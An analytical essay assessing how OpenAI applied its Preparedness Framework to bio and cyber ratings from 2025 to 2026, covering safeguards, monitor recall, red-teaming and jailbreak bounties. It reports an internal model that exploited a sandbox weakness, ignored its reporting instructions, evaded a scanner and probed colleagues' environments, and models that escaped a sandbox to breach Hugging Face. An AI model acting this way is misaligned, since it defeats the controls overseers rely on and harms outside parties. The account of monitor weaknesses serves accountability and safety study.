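By the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the evidence for a High rating was much stronger. OpenAI reported that the model answered 38 of the 60 questions on the tacit-knowledge test correctly, or 63%, about the same as a strong human expert. But the model had refused to answer many of the questions fully, so OpenAI also published an adjusted score that counts every refusal as a success. That score was 90%, above the experts' consensus score of 80%, which OpenAI now uses as an indicator of High capability.

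The adjusted score is an upper limit, because the model would presumably have got some of the refused questions wrong. The two scores imply that it refused 16 questions and answered 44, 38 of them correctly. That is about 86% of the questions it attempted, which is still above the threshold, although the refused questions may have been harder than the rest.

For another test, TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote down 52 procedures they had used in their own laboratories and introduced subtle mistakes. An expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4%. GPT-6 Astra scored 48% even with its refusals counted against it, and 63% with them counted in its favour. OpenAI thought both tests might be close to saturated and was considering retiring them.

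OpenAI's wording had also changed by 17 November 2026, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quoted OpenAI's conclusion that both models "meet" the High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities. In 2025 it had only "treated" models as High, as a precaution. The later finding supports OpenAI's original argument that a series of small steps would take its models past the threshold, but it does not show that ChatGPT Agent had already crossed it.

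SecureBio's results provide some outside support. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the new model a score of about 61% on SecureBio's virology test, compared with 42% for o3 and 21.6% for human experts. SecureBio found no sudden jump in biological ability over GPT-6 Astra, and the new model did worse on two of its other tests. SecureBio published this summary itself and kept control of its methods, so readers do not have to rely on OpenAI's description, as they largely did in 2025.

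The report shows that the rating still had practical consequences. On 26 October, SecureBio received an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with some of the biological safeguards switched off. This version refused only 2% of requests in a test of whether a model would help someone evade DNA order screening, while earlier models tested in the same way had refused them all. SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. Versions with the full safeguards refused every request throughout.

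OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra four prediction tasks to test whether its models are approaching the Critical level, at which they could help an expert create a new kind of threat. The tasks use unpublished or specially prepared laboratory data. They are harmless in themselves but stand in for skills that could be dangerous elsewhere.

| What the model had to predict | Best score for GPT-6 Astra | Provisional threshold |
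|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a virus used in gene therapy assemble | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How mutations change the function of a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which animal cells some bat coronaviruses can enter | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Which mutations appear as bacterial viruses and their hosts evolve | 12.58 | 9.40 (lower is better) |

The model missed all four thresholds, most of them by a wide margin. But OpenAI called the thresholds preliminary and said they were hard to set. It based the last three partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It had also just retired an older test after finding that the name of a computer setting contained a clue to the answer, and that some unfinished versions of the model had noticed the clue.

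OpenAI asked two leading experts in pandemic science to look for new biological threats using a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quoted their verdict that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats. Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of system cards, doubted that the new models were Critical in biology but was not confident, partly because a model might deliberately do badly on such tests.

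OpenAI could repeat the mistake it may have made with o3 if it waits for clear proof before applying the Critical rules. Its reasoning from July 2025 would require it to act once a model is close to the Critical threshold.

### What the rating cost

The biggest drawback was for people with legitimate reasons to ask about dangerous biology. Because of the High rating, OpenAI trained ChatGPT Agent never to give detailed, practical help on "dual-use" subjects, which have both beneficial and harmful applications. One example is research on modifying viruses, which could lead to a vaccine or a weapon. Even when the system worked as intended, a vaccine researcher could therefore get a general explanation but not a detailed laboratory procedure.

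The safeguards also blocked some harmless answers by mistake. An automated filter picked out conversations about biology and sent them to a second model, which decided whether the user could see the answer. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, about 65% of the answers the second model flagged were of the kind OpenAI wanted to stop, according to biology experts' labels, and the rest were false alarms. The share of false alarms could be lower in everyday use, because most ordinary questions are easier to judge, or higher, because dangerous requests are much rarer than in the test.

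OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards would sometimes block safe uses, and said it accepted this to catch more of the dangerous ones. Heidecke had explained why in June, telling Axios that such systems needed to reach something like "near perfection".

The rating also created work that continued after the launch. OpenAI had to run the first filter on all of ChatGPT Agent's traffic, checking users' messages, the model's use of tools and its final answers. It needed experts in biological threats to review suspicious accounts, a team to fix newly discovered weaknesses, and a programme to reward outsiders who found universal jailbreaks. OpenAI took on these staff and computing expenses again with each later model that it treated as High. They are small compared with the cost of withholding a product, which the rating did not require once OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient.

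OpenAI's remedy for researchers was to give fuller answers to people it had vetted, but it was still building this programme when ChatGPT Agent came out. On 29 May 2026, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* that it was widening access to its life-sciences model for approved developers and US government partners working on biodefence and public health. Such programmes reduce the burden on established institutions, but do less for a student or small laboratory that has a good reason to ask and no easy way to prove it.

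## The safeguards on ChatGPT Agent and how well they tested

OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent High in biology, so it could release it only with safeguards that would "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In June 2025, a month before the launch, OpenAI had promised not to release a High model until it was confident it had dealt with the risks. It said this could mean delaying the release, limiting who could use the model or switching off features, "even if it disappoints users".

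OpenAI had argued that earlier models were too weak to need special safeguards. It could not argue this about ChatGPT Agent, so the case for releasing it depended on how well its safeguards worked.

### How OpenAI expected an attack to happen

OpenAI first worked with outside biosecurity experts to identify how someone might use ChatGPT Agent to cause mass harm. They considered novices trying to make a known biological threat, which is the danger that defines the High threshold, and experts who wanted help with a known threat. The threshold does not cover the second case, but the biosecurity experts raised it and OpenAI decided to guard against it too.

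They then mapped the stages someone would go through to obtain or modify a known respiratory virus and listed dozens of techniques. They called a step "critical" if an attacker who failed at it would have to give up or lose a lot of time, if different kinds of attacker would commonly face it, and if AI could help substantially with it. OpenAI concluded in the system card that an attacker would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months.

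If this is right, safeguards that occasionally let through a dangerous answer can still prevent a disaster, as long as OpenAI notices the person asking. The worst failure would be a universal jailbreak, because an attacker could use it at every step.

OpenAI also sorted biological content into three classes, which Teran compared to a traffic light. Red covers weapons-related help with almost no legitimate use, such as help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Yellow covers practical, dual-use help with designing, modifying, growing or deploying a biological agent that can reproduce itself. Green covers general explanations that would not enable anyone to carry out an experiment.

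### The layers

OpenAI trained the model to refuse all red requests and to give only general answers to yellow ones. It expected some users to get around this training, so it added the two automated monitors: a fast topic classifier that flags biology content, and a reasoning model that assigns each response to one of the three classes. The monitors check each exchange at several stages, so there is usually more than one chance to stop a dangerous exchange.

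If an answer still gets through, OpenAI relies on automated scans and expert reviewers to find the user. It bans offenders and may report extreme cases to the police. It says it also has measures to stop banned users from returning under another account, but does not describe them.

A repair team collects reports of new jailbreaks from social media, from ChatGPT Agent's own traffic and from a bug bounty for outsiders. It checks whether it can reproduce each one and whether the monitors missed it. The team may then patch the monitors, change the policy or ask for the model to be retrained.

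OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts. OpenAI chose the participants and required them to sign confidentiality agreements. Testing began on 29 July, twelve days after ChatGPT Agent's release, so the bounty could improve the safeguards but played no part in the decision to launch.

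Security controls, the remaining layer, protect the model's weights from theft, above all those of the helpful-only version.

By June, OpenAI had put early versions of the same protections on models such as o3, and it used that experience to improve the monitors and fix problems in human review.

### What the tests measured

OpenAI tested the model's training and the two monitors separately.

| Layer | Test material | Result |
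|---|---|---|
| Model training | Hard prompts from specialists with PhDs relevant to biosafety | 87.9% of answers were safe |
| Model training | Filtered prompts resembling real traffic, mostly about weapons or dual-use work | 96.9% of answers were safe |
| Topic classifier | A sample representing ordinary traffic | It recognised 96.0% of biology content |
| Reasoning monitor | Difficult cases labelled by biology experts | It caught 83.8% of the content it should have caught |

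OpenAI compared ChatGPT Agent with o4-mini, a smaller model that it did not consider High. o4-mini answered safely on 77.9% of the hard prompts and 90.5% of the filtered ones. A more useful comparison is with o3, which is from the same family as ChatGPT Agent, but OpenAI did not publish o3's scores until August, in the GPT-5 system card. o3 answered safely on 82.9% of the hard prompts and 89.9% of the filtered ones, compared with 87.9% and 96.9% for ChatGPT Agent.

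The figures for the monitors measure recall, the share of the target material that a detector finds. OpenAI set the classifier to find at least 95% of biology content, accepting that up to 5% could never reach the reasoning monitor.

OpenAI tested the reasoning monitor on harder cases, including jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version and borderline cases between the yellow and green classes. The monitor would probably do better on a plainly dangerous request than it did in this test. However, OpenAI already knew about the jailbreaks it tested, and a real attacker might use a new one.

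These figures give a rough idea of how the layers might work together. Suppose a user sends a prompt as hard as those the specialists wrote. The model gives an unsafe answer 12.1% of the time. To block that answer, the classifier must recognise it as biology and the reasoning monitor must then judge it dangerous:

0.960 × 0.838 ≈ 0.804

The two monitors together would catch about 80.4% of unsafe answers and miss 19.6%. If the monitors' failures had nothing to do with the model's failures, the share of hard attempts that got through would be:

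0.121 × 0.196 ≈ 0.024

That is about 2.4%, or one attempt in 42. The same calculation for the filtered production prompts gives about 0.6%.

The true rate could be quite different, because the figures come from different test sets. OpenAI measured the classifier on ordinary conversations, in which few people disguise their questions, and the reasoning monitor on unusually difficult ones. The layers may also fail together. A prompt that hides its purpose well enough to get past the model may get past the reasoning monitor too, since both are language models that judge much the same text. OpenAI's published figures are compatible with any rate from zero, if the monitors caught every unsafe answer the model gave, to 12.1% of hard attempts, if they missed every one.

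Even 2.4% is a high rate if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker would have more than a 50% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer within 29 attempts, and a 91% chance within 100. Heidecke had told Axios before the launch that neither 99% nor "even one in 100,000 performance" would be enough, and the training and monitors fell far short of that standard in these tests.

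On the same assumptions, the monitors would catch about four unsafe answers for each one they missed. An attacker would usually set off several warnings before getting one useful answer, and would need many useful answers to build a weapon. If OpenAI bans accounts that set off warnings, the attacker should lose access long before finishing. But a universal jailbreak that also evaded the monitors would set off few warnings or none, so OpenAI made preventing such jailbreaks the main aim of its work on safeguards.

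### What the specialists and FAR.AI found

OpenAI asked 16 testers to attack a pre-release version of ChatGPT Agent with early versions of the monitors switched on. All the testers had a PhD relevant to biosafety and had tested OpenAI's reasoning models before. Each chose a scoring guide based on one of the routes to a weapon that OpenAI had identified, and tried to get the agent to supply as much of the information listed in the guide as possible.

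The testers made 110 submissions that they considered unsafe, each containing one or more conversations. They made another 69 that they thought were safe but worth checking, including 25 in which the model seemed too cautious. Of the 179 submissions, 16 scored above OpenAI's internal threshold for biological risk. OpenAI reported that before the launch it had either fixed the problem in each case or decided on review that its policy allowed the content.

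OpenAI did not publish how many of the 16 it fixed and how many it reclassified as acceptable. If it fixed most of them, the exercise found and removed real weaknesses, but if it reclassified most of them, its policy was more permissive than its own scoring guides. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI acknowledged that its rules on dual-use research might sometimes conflict with experts' judgment, though it thought it was more likely to block too much than too little. The 16 out of 179 should not be read as a 9% success rate, because the testers submitted only the conversations they thought worth reporting.

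FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, spent 40 hours over two weeks attacking ChatGPT Agent. It found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which got past some of the safeguard layers but not all. It also criticised the design for relying heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, because an attacker who defeated that monitoring might defeat the whole system. FAR.AI accepted that a monitor with access to the reasoning has an advantage, because it can take the model's intentions into account. It concluded that ChatGPT Agent seemed more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

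The outside group's result was favourable, but 40 hours is short compared with the weeks or months of effort in OpenAI's account of an attack. UK AISI, with more time and inside information, had found the seven universal jailbreaks that OpenAI says it patched. After a patch, nobody knows how hard the next jailbreak will be to find until someone looks. OpenAI conceded that people might find new universal jailbreaks after launch, but argued that the difficulty of finding them, the bans and the repair team made this risk acceptably small.

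### The test on novices

OpenAI also tested whether ChatGPT Agent helped people without biological training. It first tried the method on experienced testers with no biosafety background, then used contractors trained in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, but not biology.

Participants spent at least a day getting used to ChatGPT Agent. Each then took two one-hour quizzes with 10 to 15 long-answer questions. For one quiz they could use search engines and other resources but no language model, and for the other they could also use ChatGPT Agent. The questions were about producing abrin, a plant poison, or anthrax, a disease caused by bacteria. Graders gave partial credit based on how specific and complete an answer was.

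| Quiz | Without ChatGPT Agent | With ChatGPT Agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) | +5.8 points |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) | −0.9 points |

The margins are 95% confidence intervals. The group sizes suggest that most people took one quiz on each subject, and that about five of those who took the abrin quiz unaided did not complete the anthrax quiz with the agent.

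OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, which it defined as a Cohen's d of 0.6. Cohen's d is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. The published margins imply a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points for abrin and 27 for anthrax, so an effect of 0.6 would mean the agent raised the average score by about 14 points for abrin or 16 for anthrax. The measured effects were about 0.26 for abrin and slightly below zero for anthrax.

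OpenAI reported p-values of 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax. Researchers usually test whether there is any effect at all, and take a small p-value as evidence that there is. OpenAI instead tested whether the effect was larger than 0.6. A p-value of 0.95 means that if the true effect were exactly 0.6, only 5% of such studies would produce a smaller result than OpenAI's. For anthrax the figure is 1%. Results this low would be surprising if ChatGPT Agent greatly improved novices' scores, so they are fairly good evidence that it did not.

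The study does not rule out a smaller effect. By a rough calculation from the published margins, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 15 for abrin, and from a loss of 13 to a gain of 11 for anthrax. A gain of 5 or 10 points could matter if it got some people past a step they would otherwise have failed.

The abrin scores were about twice as spread out with ChatGPT Agent as without it, so a few participants may have benefited much more than the average suggests. The two groups may instead have differed from the start. However, the study was not designed to identify unusually resourceful and persistent novices, the people OpenAI's own experts had worried about most.

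Participants used a pre-release version of the ordinary product, presumably with its safeguards on. The study shows how much the protected product could help a novice, but little about what the underlying model could do without safeguards. It also measured written answers, not laboratory work. In June, OpenAI said it was investing in studies of how novices perform harmless laboratory tasks with AI's help, which would be closer to the real danger.

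OpenAI described the exercise as "not a perfect proxy for real world conditions", but then relied on it for a much stronger claim. One remaining risk was that users might gradually collect dangerous knowledge by asking for more and more detail or combining harmless-looking answers from many sessions. OpenAI called this risk low, "as demonstrated by" the finding that novices could not gain significant uplift. But participants had one hour for each quiz, so the study could not show what someone might put together over several weeks. OpenAI had also tested only for a large effect, which the word "significant" obscures. It repeated the argument in August to justify releasing GPT-5.

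### Whether bans would stop a determined user

To test its enforcement, OpenAI ran two days of the testers' traffic through its normal system for finding offenders. The system flagged every tester active on those days for urgent human review, and staff then banned their accounts. This shows that OpenAI could identify people who attacked the product intensively. An attacker who mixed a few dangerous questions with months of ordinary ones would be harder to spot.

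OpenAI also does not say in the card how long the bans took or whether the banned testers tried to come back. A ban is of little use if the person can open another account the same day, and OpenAI listed multiple accounts and stolen accounts among the weaknesses an attacker might exploit. ChatGPT Agent was initially available only on paid plans, which made new accounts more expensive and somewhat easier to trace, but $20 or even $200 would not deter someone serious about building a weapon.

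OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had already suggested better tests, which would measure how many accounts testers could create without being noticed, how quickly reviewers acted, and how long it took to patch a known jailbreak. These were offered as examples, so OpenAI broke no promise by leaving them out, but the results would have addressed the most obvious objection to relying on bans.

Banning users became more complicated three weeks later with GPT-5, the first High model OpenAI released through its application programming interface (API), which developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. OpenAI may not know who a developer's customers are, so it introduced an identifier that developers can attach to each customer. This lets OpenAI block one person without cutting off the whole service. Developers do not have to use the identifier at first, but OpenAI may withdraw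 access from those who refuse to use it after repeated dangerous requests.

### The dispute over security

OpenAI had to meet the framework's High standard for security during development. This covers several overlapping barriers against intruders, strict limits on which employees can access a model, staff on call at all hours, and regular outside audits. Under the standard, OpenAI should also periodically publish a summary of the main audit findings.

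The ChatGPT Agent card has one paragraph on security, followed by a sentence about OpenAI increasing its security investments as its models improve. The paragraph mentions access control, hardened infrastructure, restrictions on data leaving OpenAI's systems, monitoring, and teams that look for intruders and disloyal employees. Most of it repeats the June announcement, which OpenAI published before it had treated any model as High. The GPT-5 card contains almost the same paragraph.

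OpenAI wrote in the card that it had activated "the associated safeguards", which may or may not include the security controls. It did not say that it had met the High security standard, and it reported no audit results.

OpenAI has a reasonable excuse for leaving out details, because a full description of its defences would help a thief, and the framework allows redactions. Readers who trust the company can infer that it met the standard, since its own rules required it to. But OpenAI could have stated that it complied, and named the auditor, without helping anyone break in.

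Even an explicit statement would have been hard to check. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that outsiders cannot judge a company's security from general principles such as giving employees no more access than they need. The commentary suggests that OpenAI could disclose which kinds of attacker it expects to withstand, or report that competent testers had tried a particular attack and failed.

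The evidence that OpenAI kept its promises is stronger on misuse than on security. OpenAI demonstrably put safeguards against misuse in place before the release, and outsiders tested them by trying to break them, but only OpenAI judged whether they were sufficient. Public evidence does not show whether OpenAI met its own security standard.

### How the safeguards held up after launch

Most of the later evidence comes from tests of GPT-5. OpenAI used the same two monitors for GPT-5 as for ChatGPT Agent. It did not repeat its recall tests, but it let people attack the new product. Because the underlying model was different, the results apply only partly to ChatGPT Agent.

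Nineteen testers with doctorates in biology spent about 380 hours attacking GPT-5 through the API and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that only three contained information specific enough to be useful in developing a weapon, and wrote that its output monitor would have blocked them.

A larger group attacked GPT-5 on a platform run by Gray Swan, a company that organises such contests. They made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 good-quality jailbreaks, a success rate of just under 1%. OpenAI checked 60 examples, ten for each of the six kinds of attack found. The monitor would have blocked 58, and the other two were grading mistakes. This is much better than the monitor's 83.8% on OpenAI's hard cases, and suggests that most people who could fool the model would still have failed to get a dangerous answer.

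Skilled professionals at FAR.AI did better in 80 hours of testing GPT-5 over a week, but the published accounts of what they achieved differ. OpenAI wrote that FAR.AI had found a potential way past the monitoring, but that the method greatly reduced the quality of the answers, and that no attack evaded every layer while producing high-quality answers. FAR.AI wrote in its third-quarter newsletter, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), that it had been able to "fully bypass all real-time safeguards".

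The two accounts may describe the same attack. An answer can get past every monitor and still be too garbled to be of much use, and "real-time safeguards" would not include a later ban. But a reader of OpenAI's version would think the defences had held, while a reader of FAR.AI's would think they had failed and needed repair. FAR.AI also reported that OpenAI fixed the vulnerability before release, and that GPT-5's safeguards were stronger than o3's. This outside confirmation supports OpenAI's claim that it can repair weaknesses quickly.

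A separate attack by UK AISI evaded every layer of safeguards, and OpenAI was still patching the vulnerability when it published the GPT-5 system card on launch day. In the meantime, OpenAI relied on bans to stop anyone from developing such an attack.

Multiplying the layers' failure rates gives an estimate of 2.4%. That is probably too high for ordinary users, who rarely got past both the model and the monitor. It is too low for an expert who finds one method that defeats every layer, because that method may work nearly every time until OpenAI fixes the flaw.

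The bug bounty could have provided a continuous public record of how hard such jailbreaks are to find. OpenAI announced a similar bounty that September (*GPT‑5 bio bug bounty*, 2025) and later ran another for GPT-5.5. In July 2026, it made the bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). It did not say in the announcement whether anyone had won the earlier prizes. OpenAI may have raised the reward because jailbreaks had become harder to find, or simply because it was more anxious to find them. Participants cannot settle the matter because they have signed confidentiality agreements.

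OpenAI has kept the basic design. According to NeuralTrust, a security company that analysed the GPT-5.6 system card in 2026, a topic classifier and a reasoning model still check every conversation, now for cyber as well as biological dangers. For two versions of GPT-5.6, Sol and Terra, OpenAI added classifiers that examine the model's internal activity while it writes. If that activity suggests harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer until a separate check clears or blocks it. This could help against prompts with disguised wording, which might get past both the model and a text-only monitor.

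## The first Critical rating, and the pauses of 2026

OpenAI designed the safeguards on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 mainly to stop people from misusing a finished product. In 2026 the Preparedness Framework's cybersecurity rules also began to constrain OpenAI. Those rules also cover a model's own harmful actions, and at the Critical level they require safeguards throughout development, "irrespective of deployment plans". Keeping this commitment can require OpenAI to stop work on a model that has no customers yet, which may be a far greater sacrifice than adding a filter to a chatbot.

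### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 10 December 2025 OpenAI said it was planning as though its new models could reach the High level in cybersecurity. In *OpenAI*, a brief Bloomberg notice, Coulton (2025) listed some preparations, including training models to respond safely to harmful requests and setting up a "Frontier Risk Council" of experienced cyber defenders. ITPro reported that OpenAI would also hire outside organisations to attack its systems and set up a scheme for trusted partners.

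A promise to plan as though something were true is almost impossible to break. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 the next day and treated it as High in biology but not in cybersecurity. A better test came in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programmers and the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI did so as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the High threshold.

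The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its safety framework required against misalignment, which is behaviour that goes against the developers' intentions. The group argued that OpenAI had also broken California's new law, which requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model had both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work unsupervised for long periods. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

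The framework's wording favours the critics. Its table of duties requires the safeguards for a model with a High cyber rating and large-scale internal use, and OpenAI's own programmers were presumably using a coding model widely. OpenAI may well have meant the rule to cover only models that can also act alone for long periods, since other models have fewer chances to do damage. But it explained this reading only when the rule first became relevant to one of its products. The release of GPT-5.3-Codex is not an example of a promise kept, because OpenAI either broke the promise, as the critics say, or was not yet bound by it, as OpenAI says.

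### A model that would not stop

Long-range autonomy did not remain hypothetical for long. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model, designed to work by itself for very long periods, had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim in geometry. The model's persistence also caused the first in a series of pauses and other restrictions:

| What OpenAI did | Did the framework require it? | Before or after harm? | Main cost |
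|---|---|---|---|
| Paused internal access to a long-running model (reported 20 July) | Not clearly | After unauthorised actions that did little known damage | Staff temporarily lost a powerful tool |
| Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest run (announced 18 August) | Partly | After the Hugging Face breach | Delayed research, and about 20% more computing on monitored work |
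| Rated Astra Critical and limited its cyber features (1 September) | Yes | After the breach, but before any known harm from Astra | A delayed release and restricted sales |
| Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models (20 September to 1 October) | Probably, if the model involved was Critical | After a model reached the internet, with no known damage | Eleven days of frontier work, and one abandoned model |
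| Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra (reported 28 September) | Not clearly | Before release | A launch planned for October |
| Introduced safety cases and staged reviews (described 18 November) | No | After the year's incidents | Slower releases |

OpenAI first let a limited number of staff use the long-running model under monitoring. The model soon did things that tests run before this internal use had not predicted. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, while this one often kept looking for a way around it.

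In one exercise, the model had to speed up the training of a small language model and report its results only on Slack. The public benchmark it was working on asks entrants to post their results on GitHub, and the model followed those instructions instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to keep it from reaching outside systems, and then posted its work publicly. In another exercise, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and deliberately evaded a scanner that had blocked its first attempt.

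OpenAI paused access. It wrote new tests based on these failures, trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and built a monitor that follows a whole session, because steps that are each acceptable can add up to something nobody would have approved. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour than before. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity, including an unjustified attempt to enter other employees' computing environments.

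OpenAI had restored limited access several weeks before it told the public about the pause. The framework did not clearly require the pause, since use of the model was still limited, so it counts more as a good act than as a promise kept. Outsiders can confirm that the GitHub post was public and that several later record-setting entries to the benchmark cited it, but they have to rely on OpenAI for the pause itself, including how long it lasted.

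### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks, the models escaped their sandbox and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. Attacking Hugging Face was not their assigned task.

Constantin reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on what it considered the riskiest work, the internal use of frontier models and frontier training runs, and had not monitored some other runs that used tools. It later tested the safeguards on its public products against the incident and concluded that they would have prevented it. If so, OpenAI already had adequate safeguards but had not applied them to its own experiments.

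OpenAI can argue that the breach did not violate the framework, because a cyber test is not "large-scale" internal use. But the rule is weak on this point, because it does not require OpenAI to guard against a model's own actions until many people are using the model, and a single test was enough to harm another company.

### The August slowdown

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then decided case by case which other work could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced this pause on 18 August without giving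 its dates.

By then OpenAI had a second reason for caution. On the evening of 6 August, after several days of tests and expert assessments, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, the model it would release as GPT-6 Astra. It disclosed this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically because of its cyber abilities.

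The August measures therefore had two causes, so they should not all count as evidence that OpenAI kept its Critical promise. OpenAI later wrote that the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face incident and covered some of Astra's training. The pause may have begun before the Astra results came in, as a response to harm already done. The restrictions on Astra from 7 August are much better evidence, because OpenAI had published the rule sixteen months earlier and applied it before Astra was known to have hurt anyone.

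OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tried smaller ones under the new controls. It restarted the large run on 28 August, but was still holding back some smaller experiments in September.

### What the monitoring cost

In the new monitoring system, detectors examine a model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a small unit of text. They pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which check the model's actions and reasoning for problems such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

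OpenAI requires this for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the requirement also covers all other use with tools.

OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses computing equal to roughly 20% of the inference being monitored. Inference means running a model, as opposed to updating its weights. Constantin called this "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it because the 20% applies only to monitored inference. If that made up a quarter of OpenAI's computing, for example, the monitoring would add about 5% to the total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI did not disclose what share of its computing it monitors. A spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost on to customers.

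Even so, this is one of the few safety costs OpenAI has quantified, and it recurs with every monitored run. The delays may have been more expensive. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it accepted those delays while it and Anthropic were both preparing to go public. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* pointed out that Anthropic had said only days earlier that it did not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report.

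OpenAI also had selfish reasons to slow down. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, considered the effort legitimate but told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had already left, including Johannes Heidecke, who had overseen the safeguards on ChatGPT Agent. Another breach would have been bad for a company about to go public. Freedman said how long such efforts last will depend on market pressure and how hard it is to verify that models are aligned. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, was more encouraging, and argued that a company should take as long as it needs to meet a reasonable safety standard instead of waiting for a fixed period.

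### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold if it can either find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

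Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that some of these flaws were in the model's training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led sessions, it also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and combined them into complete attacks.

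This evidence is more direct than the written tests used for OpenAI's biological ratings, because an attack on software either works or fails. OpenAI also dropped its usual precautionary wording and said that Astra "meets" the threshold.

The rating also had some commercial value for OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that the company sees sales of AI for defending against cyberattacks as a crucial source of revenue, and those customers can take a Critical rating as a sign that the product is very capable. But OpenAI at first gave only a handful of partners access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, which limited sales of the feature that the rating made attractive. It also warned that its safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

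OpenAI strengthened two kinds of safeguard before the release. To limit misuse, it trained Astra to refuse forbidden requests more reliably. In tests using cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% would still have to get past the monitors around the model.

To prevent harmful actions by the model itself, OpenAI relied on alignment training and a monitor that can stop a task. It tested the training with a simulation based on the Hugging Face breach, which gave the model very hard or impossible tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. With its production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. However, UK AISI's simulations later that month, described under government testing, found Astra more likely than its predecessors to make another kind of unauthorised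 attack.

OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning and two days after confirming the rating. As with ChatGPT Agent, it announced the formal rating only once it considered the safeguards sufficient. This time, though, it had warned the public beforehand and slowed its work in the meantime.

### Whether the safeguards came in time

The framework requires Critical safeguards when a model under development "reaches" the threshold. If that word is read literally, OpenAI was probably late, because a model has an ability before anyone measures it, and Astra's tests took several days. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools only on 7 August, so Astra probably had Critical abilities without Critical safeguards for some period, perhaps a short one. The length of that period depends on when during training Astra crossed the threshold.

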